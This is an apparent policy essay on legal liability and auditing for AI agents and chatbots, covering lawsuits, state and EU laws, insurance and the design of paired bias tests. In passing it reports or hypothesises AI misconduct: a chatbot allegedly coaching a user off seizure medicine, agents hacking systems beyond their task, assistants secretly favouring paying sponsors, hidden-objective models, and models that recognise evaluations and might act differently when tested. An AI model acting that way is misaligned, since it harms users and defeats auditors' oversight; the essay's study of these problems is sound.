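In a suit filed on 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine and discouraged her from telling her doctors. She died in February. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the case involved an older version and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Improvements in newer models do not show that the older one was reasonably safe when she used it. Neither complaint has established a standard of care. The settlements that Holland & Knight reports in five suits over chatbots and young people's mental health have not established one either, because no court ruled on what care the companies owed.

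Legislators have acted faster than the courts. Some laws regulate what a chatbot says about itself. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse" and that Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Other states ban the service, and Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban spares courts from defining competent therapy by software, but it also keeps out any product that might be safer than having no therapist.

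Mondaq reports that a New York bill the state Senate passed in May 2026 would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the Senate removed a provision that would have let users sue.

Utah's pilots let companies use software to provide some care while doctors check a shrinking share of the software's decisions. According to Holland & Knight, the state has agreed only to suspend certain licensing rules for the companies involved. It has not lowered the standard of care or protected them from malpractice claims, so an injured patient can still sue even if the software passed every test in the pilot.

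## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

When an AI agent causes a loss, several companies may have contributed to it, although the user has usually dealt with only one. Suppose a customer asks the AI agent on a travel company's website for a refundable hotel room. The agent books a room for $2,400 and tells her she can cancel. Her plans change, and the hotel keeps the money because the rate was non-refundable. The travel company rents the agent from an application builder, which made it using a developer's model.

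The customer bears the loss first. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that in nearly every US state a contract made by software can bind a person or business even if nobody reviewed it. She had not authorised this booking, but the hotel may rely on apparent authority, which binds someone whose own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that an agent had permission. According to Mondaq, the law on when consumers' AI agents can bind them is unsettled. If the booking binds her, she needs someone to reimburse her.

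| Legal theory | Whom it reaches | Difficulty in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The travel company | Its terms may limit what it owes |
| Negligence | The travel company, and perhaps the builder and developer | US courts often reject claims for purely financial loss against companies that had no dealings with the claimant |
| Product liability | The builder and the developer | It mainly covers injury and damaged property |
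| Responsibility for an agent | The travel company, for what its staff and software do on its behalf | It does not by itself reach the companies that supplied the software |

### The business that offers the chatbot

Her claim against the travel company resembles one that a Canadian passenger won. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page stating that passengers could not claim after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

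In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement to a passenger as negligent misrepresentation. The passenger had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

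Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, and said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts. It also did not settle whether a contract could have protected the airline, because Air Canada cited its conditions of carriage but did not produce the relevant part.

The loss was purely financial, so the reasoning fits the hotel customer's case well. But it depends on a misleading statement. If the agent had truthfully described a poor room and recommended it because the hotel paid a commission, her claim would have to rest on a duty of loyalty or a duty to disclose the payment.

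### Reaching the company that supplied the software

Mobley v. Workday, discussed earlier on the question of whose agent a software supplier is, shows how someone can sue a supplier directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

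The federal discrimination laws at issue apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be liable under this wording if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software carries out that function.

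At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a supplier that secretly makes its software screen out people who attended historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be. Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated, but allowed the claim that its software disproportionately harmed protected groups, which does not require intent.

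An agent normally works under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect the rules Workday uses to screen applicants. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers still have a right of control because they can end the contract, reconfigure features, audit results and override particular rejections. Every customer can end a contract, so that power proves little, but the power to override a rejection is stronger evidence of control. Chang would not treat suppliers as agents if they only provide a tool, such as a database that does not score applicants.

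Workday says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. This supports its position that employers make the decisions, but it also makes Workday look more like an agent working under the employers' control.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let older applicants across the country join the age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have the case dismissed and indicated that California law may protect applicants in other states. The applicants then asked to bring their other claims as a class action. Their experts found that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more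 than 18 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but differences among employers and in applicants' qualifications might, without any bias in the software.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

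Even if Mobley wins, Workday will not owe applicants loyalty, because its principals are the employers. No statute makes a travel company's agents liable to the hotel customer, either. Product liability would help her only if courts extended it to financial loss. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but that case concerned a teenager's suicide.

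### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would now fail under California law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Under this rule, none of the three companies in the hotel case could blame the agent's independent choice.

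The statute creates no new right to sue and does not define harm, so it applies to financial loss or disloyalty only where another law already provides a claim. A defendant can still dispute causation, show that another company was more at fault, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The last argument may partly restore the defence that the statute bars, because a developer that cannot claim the agent acted alone can still claim that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. That claim should weaken as companies publish more incidents of agents taking unexpected steps to complete a task.

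### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, so both an application builder and a model developer may be liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer.

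The user with the penicillin allergy, whose reaction followed a program's bad advice, shows how the directive helps with evidence:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the program was defective.
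- If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption, and can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product, but a software maker cannot use that defence if the defect came from software or a missing safety update within its control.

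These rules do not help the hotel customer or the buyer who overpaid for a kettle. The directive compensates financial losses only when they follow from a listed harm, such as the allergic user's lost wages after her injury. The listed harms include medically recognised psychological harm but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. EU countries may not widen the directive's liability, but their contract and negligence laws still apply. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

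### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI agents. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Developers would be liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a definition of harm that includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Nudging a shopper towards a slightly worse hotel would hardly meet that description. But the bill probably also covers financial injury, so the shopper could try to argue that a careful developer would not have built in the bias.

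Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, expressly covers financial harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would also treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Both measures are designed to compensate people for harm, so neither offers an obvious way to make the provider give up a secret commission if the user did not overpay.

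Hawley's second bill deals with computer break-ins. Suppose the travel agent can't cancel the room, so it finds an exposed staff password and uses it to enter the hotel's reservation system. Existing hacking laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct, as Dickinson Wright explains, and nobody at the travel company or the developer intended the break-in. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

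Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. But an assistant can favour a sponsor without hacking anything, because the user has already given it access to her account.

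| Measure | Purely financial loss | Disloyalty | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | If another law covers it | If another law covers it | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No, unless it leads to injury or other listed damage | Applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably | Only if it causes harm through a lack of reasonable care | Bill |
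| Trump America AI Act | Yes | Only if it causes harm that the draft covers | Draft as of March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | If hacking causes it | No | Bill |

### Contracts that move the loss back

A court may make one company pay, but that company's contracts often determine who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In most cases, Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic also promised in those terms to defend customers against certain copyright claims, which shows that developers will accept some risks if customers demand it.

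Suppose the travel agent makes the same mistake with 500 customers, who lose $1.2 million in total. The travel company paid the builder $30,000 in the past year, and the builder paid the developer $6,000. If each supplier is at fault but caps its liability at a year's fees, the loss divides as follows:

| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | $1,200,000 | $30,000 | $1,170,000 |
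| Builder | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Developer | $6,000 | Nothing | $6,000 |

The developer bears 0.5 per cent of the loss even if its model caused the mistake. A large bank can negotiate better terms, including an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from specified claims. The supplier may then insist that a person approve each important action, and refuse to pay if nobody did. A small travel company usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another supplier with similar ones.

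These arrangements do not bind the hotel customer or a regulator, as Mondaq points out. But the travel company's own terms may bind the customer and may require her to go to arbitration. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit its protection of injured people, but they can still divide the cost among themselves, and a manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

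### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

The developer and the deployer each have some control over how an agent behaves. The developer trains the model and can correct a fault for every customer at once. The deployer chooses the task, decides which accounts the agent can use, and can require approval before the agent spends money. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. A supplier in that position may not know that one customer has removed a safeguard.

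Deployers have less control in practice than this suggests, because people cannot keep up with everything agents do. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned senators about this in September 2026 (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The developer also has better information about the model, including test results and reports from many customers, while the travel company may see a handful of complaints that look like isolated errors. If the developer knew that the model often misread cancellation terms and kept quiet, there is a good case for making it bear most of the loss. The deployer knows more about its own business. If the travel company fed the agent an outdated list of hotel rates, the error came from the company's data rather than the model.

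Hawley expects liability to make developers "pay a little bit more attention" to training, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would also hold users liable for deploying agents recklessly. Reason objects that his earlier bills would make companies spend time and money on precautions that could otherwise go towards keeping America's lead in AI. That expense is real, but without liability, the customers who lose their hotel money bear the losses caused by missing precautions.

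The argument for developer liability is weakest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers often earn nothing from a particular use, cannot see it, and cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event in October 2026 considered liability harder to establish when several parties had modified such a model. If original developers were liable for harm from every later use, they might stop releasing models openly, and small companies and researchers would lose access to them.

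The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Software given away for free can still be part of a commercial activity, in which case the exemption doesn't apply. A company that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for the finished product, so the injured person still has someone to claim from.

For careless mistakes, it makes sense to let the user claim from the deployer she dealt with and let the deployer recover from a supplier that caused the fault. Capping the developer's liability at the fees it was paid defeats this arrangement, because the developer then has little to lose. If a hotel pays a secret commission, however, whichever company took the money should give it up, even if another company trained the model and a third spoke to the customer.

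### Defendants that cannot pay

The hotel customers may win their case but find that the travel company is bankrupt. Joint and several liability protects them if another company is also liable, because each company owes the full sum and bears the risk that the others cannot pay. This can be harsh on a developer that was only slightly at fault. The EU directive allows joint and several liability, and Blackburn's draft would require it where both developer and deployer contributed to the harm. If every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows, but does not require, EU countries to set up compensation schemes.

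A company with few assets also has less reason to be careful. Suppose the builder has $100,000, and its agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $5 million in losses. A $10,000 safeguard would prevent those losses. The expected loss is $50,000, so the builder should buy the safeguard under Judge Hand's formula. But the builder can lose only its $100,000, so its own expected loss is $1,000, and skipping the safeguard is cheaper. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

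Mandatory insurance can give a builder that couldn't pay a large claim more reason to install a safeguard. If the builder had to carry $5 million of cover, an insurer would charge at least $50,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so installing it would save the builder money. Customers could also collect from the insurer. Insurers can refuse cover unless a company limits what an agent may spend or keeps records of its actions. But an insured company has less to lose from a claim, so insurers usually make it pay the first part of each loss.

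Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies instead of pricing the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including the fiduciary liability cover that protects people who run employee benefit plans. Insurers have little claims history to base prices on. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, unlike fires, which rarely break out in unrelated buildings on the same day.

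A business with such an exclusion may be uninsured for the losses that its AI supplier's terms make it bear. It can sometimes buy separate cover. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI system performs well below the level it reached in testing. These policies might not pay out for a system that was already mediocre in testing.

The October panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law requires American nuclear operators to buy private insurance and to pay into a shared fund if damages from an accident exceed their coverage. It also caps their total liability. A similar pool could compensate victims of a disaster that would bankrupt one AI company. But careful developers would have to help pay for harm caused by careless ones, and if liability were capped, victims or taxpayers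 would bear any losses above the cap.

Insurance helps less with disloyalty. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and many US courts will not let a company's insurance cover the repayment of its improper gains. If the builder secretly took $240 from the hotel for each booking, it would have to repay the money from its own funds. This preserves the deterrent, but if the builder has spent the commissions and closed down, the customer cannot collect them from an insurer either.

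## Audits of loyalty and care

A court can order a company to give up a secret commission only after someone discovers it, and audits can make discovery more likely. When detection is more likely, a smaller penalty is enough to deter misconduct. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor can see, because a biased recommendation and a hidden payment leave evidence in different places.

### What the auditor can see

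An auditor who sees only outputs uses the product as a customer would. She can compare an assistant's recommendations with the best offers on the market and count its wrong answers. She may not need the provider's cooperation, although its terms of service may forbid automated testing. But she cannot tell from a fair recommendation whether the provider took a secret commission for it.

Rare mistakes take many tests to find. The medicine program that overlooked a penicillin allergy made a strange mistake in one answer in 1,000, so an auditor would need about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If those mistakes occur mainly in long conversations, 3,000 short questions might reveal none.

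An auditor who can read internal documents learns who pays the provider, what its staff earn bonuses for and which faults it knew about. The most damaging evidence against Schwab came from such documents. Documents are less useful for finding a bias that nobody at the company noticed.

An auditor with the model, logs and code can check what the software does. She could have found that nobody had programmed Wealthfront's software to watch every account for wash sales, and she can trace whether commission data reaches the part of the program that ranks products. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are much harder to interpret than ordinary code, but access to them can still help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four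 teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The experiment was small, with only four teams and one model.

| What the auditor sees | Disloyalty she can find | Carelessness she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Recommendations that favour a paying seller | Wrong or dangerous answers | A secret commission that did not change the answer |
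| Documents, contracts and incentives | Hidden payments and orders to favour a partner | Skipped tests and known faults left in place | A bias that nobody noticed |
| Model, logs and code | Payment data used in rankings, or a user's secrets sent to a seller | Missing or broken safeguards | A payment agreed outside the system |

### The paired test

To find out whether payment influences an assistant's recommendations, an auditor can change the payment and keep everything else the same. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle at the same price, and shop A has offered the provider a commission. A paired test would work as follows:

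1. The auditor writes a large set of realistic requests and fixes everything else that could affect the answer, such as the model version, the prices and the user's history.
2. She prepares two versions of the assistant. In one, shop A pays the provider a commission, and in the other nobody does.
3. She sends each request to both versions, starting a new conversation every time so that one answer cannot influence the next.
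4. She records which shop the assistant recommends, using a rule she chose in advance. Someone who does not know which version produced an answer classifies the unclear ones.
5. She compares how often each version recommended shop A.
6. She repeats the test with shop B paying. If the assistant's preference moves to shop B, the cause is the payment and not some other advantage of shop A.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a small difference between the two versions may be chance. The number of trials needed in each version, or arm, is approximately:

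n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of recommendations that shop A gets without and with the payment. Setting z₁ at 1.96 gives 5 per cent significance, which means that an unbiased assistant has a 5 per cent chance of failing the test. Setting z₂ at 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size if it exists. To detect a rise from 50 to 53 per cent:

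n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2500 + 0.2491) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The auditor therefore needs about 8,700 conversations in total. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take about 385 trials in each arm, but detecting a rise to 51 per cent would take about 39,200. The formula assumes independent trials. Repeating 50 requests 87 times each would reveal little about the other things users ask. Comparing the two answers to each request as a pair can reduce the number of trials needed.

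No individual shopper would notice a shift of three percentage points toward shop A, but over 10 million purchases it would give the shop 300,000 extra sales. At a commission of $2 a sale, the provider would earn an extra $600,000. If shop A also charged $3 more than its rival, buyers would pay an extra $900,000. The duty of loyalty forbids a provider from selling its recommendations, however small the amount.

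Passing the test does not prove that the assistant is loyal. Even if shop A got exactly the same share in both arms, with 4,350 trials in each, the true shift could still be about two percentage points. The test also misses a preference that does not depend on the payment setting. If the provider trained the model to prefer shop A, or told it to favour a checkout system that only shop A uses, switching off the commission would not remove that preference. Schwab's preset cash percentages would have passed for the same reason. In such cases the auditor also needs the contracts and internal documents.

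An outside auditor cannot change who pays the provider of a live product. She can rent a model and name a sponsor in its system prompt, as researchers have done to see whether models will favour one. This shows how the model responds to such an instruction, but not whether a particular provider has given it. To test the live product, she must get the provider's help or compare the product's recommendations before and after a commission begins.

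### The audits that governments can require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

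The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety requirements and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

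SB 315 does not cover loyalty to users. Its safety requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The shopping assistant's $3 million in overcharges is far below the $1 billion threshold, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to ask for the provider's contract with the shop.

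California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an earlier audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive, so it gives the developer some evidence of care but no immunity. The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits.

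Both California laws define a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law", which includes more than catastrophic risk. If California imposed a duty of loyalty on AI assistants, audits of the controls needed to comply with it would be covered. For now, neither law creates such a duty or requires anyone to check whether assistants are loyal.

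The European Commission has much stronger access. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model directly if this material is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

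The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the level the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

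These powers concern compliance with the AI Act, which contains no general duty of loyalty. The closest it comes is a ban on some manipulative systems that cause significant harm. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, also treats large-scale harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Secretly favouring one kettle shop would probably not meet either description. The Commission could therefore inspect the weights of a shopping assistant's model for signs of danger without asking who pays the provider.

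An older European law comes closer to auditing loyalty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the yearly independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU audits cover, among other things, whether a platform labels its advertisements and explains the main factors behind its recommendations. They can expose a hidden advertisement, but a platform may still rank products for its own benefit if it explains how.

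More audit laws are likely. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which large developers would hire government-licensed auditors, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar scheme. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City already requires audits of some hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job candidates and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

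The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

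In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices from 13. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

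The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Rejected candidates may not know that software screened them, just as shoppers may not know about a commission, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most breaches.

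Illinois has avoided part of this problem by using revenue and computing power to determine which developers its law covers, since both are easier to verify than influence on a hiring decision. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed. A law on loyalty audits could similarly cover every assistant above a certain number of users, instead of letting providers decide whether people rely on an assistant's advice.

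### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. SB 813 directs the agency to consider a similar ban on result-based payments when it designates auditors. But Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, and under AB 1405 a reasonable fee does not by itself compromise independence, so a developer can legally reward a favourable report by hiring the same firm again.

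AB 1405 goes further than Illinois on other conflicts. An auditor may not assess work that it materially designed or carried out for the client, or assign someone to audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company can still apply the day after finishing.

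A stronger remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results do not show how much was due to payment alone. A regulator could apply the same combination to AI audits, checking each auditor's work by rerunning a sample of its tests.

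When the European Commission appoints its own experts, it considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. This is a better safeguard than a ban on bonuses, but applying it strictly could leave few candidates, because many people who understand the largest models have worked for the companies that make them.

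### Testing the version that people use

A company can also pass an audit by giving the auditor a different product from the one it sells. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The provider of a shopping assistant could do something similar by removing one sentence from the system prompt before the audit. Auditors can guard against this by running unannounced tests through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers with those from the version they inspected. Signed records of which program ran would provide further evidence. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what the inspectors are testing.

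Even if the company is honest, its model may behave differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, would rate a transcript from a test as more test-like than one from real use about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for human judges. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that did could favour a sponsor in real use and in neither arm of a paired test, so the auditor would find no shift.

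Auditors can make a test harder for a model to recognise by basing their requests on real conversations, with identifying details removed but spelling mistakes and digressions left in. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can also try to suppress the signals linked to recognising a test. Anthropic did this with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is another reason to give auditors access to more than a model's outputs.

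Frequent updates are a simpler problem. Illinois requires one audit a year, but a provider can change a system prompt in minutes. An auditor can address this by repeating the paired test automatically whenever the model, its instructions or the provider's commercial partners change. If each conversation costs five cents, 8,700 of them cost $435. But repeated testing produces false alarms. At 5 per cent significance, an unbiased assistant tested every week would fail two to three times a year on average, so the auditor should confirm a failure with new requests before accusing anyone. She should also keep the requests secret, because the provider could otherwise train the model to pass.

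### Criteria that a company can fail

An audit means little if its criteria are so vague that every company passes. The law firm Akerman points out that SB 315 checks whether developers follow their own stated protocols and does not judge which models or outputs are good. The Act lists the subjects a safety plan must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer, so a company can pass more easily by promising less.

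At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. They must also disclose any part of the audit's scope they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. These disclosures should make it harder to present a narrow audit as a thorough one, but they do not give auditors a standard for judging loyalty.

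*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a procedure for such an audit. The auditor first establishes the context in which the system works, whom it serves and what is in those people's best interests, and then tests for loyalty and care. The shopping assistant serves the shopper, not the partner shop, and her interests include price, quality and delivery time. The paper also draws on earlier work by Anthony Aguirre and others to list more specific duties that the law might impose on AI assistants. An assistant should have no conflicts of interest, be open about the objectives it pursues, point out potential conflicts clearly and ask the user for adequate input.

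An auditor could turn the duty of loyalty into a measurable rule that a company can clearly fail. For example, switching on a commission may not raise a partner shop's share of recommendations by more than one percentage point. This limit should reflect only what the test can reliably measure, because treating any smaller shift as acceptable would permit some disloyalty under a duty that is meant to be strict. If the auditor finds an instruction to favour the partner shop, the assistant should fail even if the measured shift is half a point.

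## Registration, certification and removal from a register

A provider that fails an audit has little reason to change if it can keep selling the same assistant. A lawyer who seriously betrays her clients can lose the right to practise, even if no client can prove a loss. The nearest equivalent for software is permission to operate, which a regulator grants to the provider and can withdraw.

Registration puts a company on an official list, so the regulator knows who is responsible for a product. It works as a licence only if the law reserves some activity for registered companies. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a published standard. It can influence customers, courts and regulators, but a company without a certificate can usually still trade. Deregistration removes a company from the list. A deregistered robo-adviser generally can't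 lawfully manage clients' money for a fee. Removal from a purely informational list would mainly harm a company's reputation.

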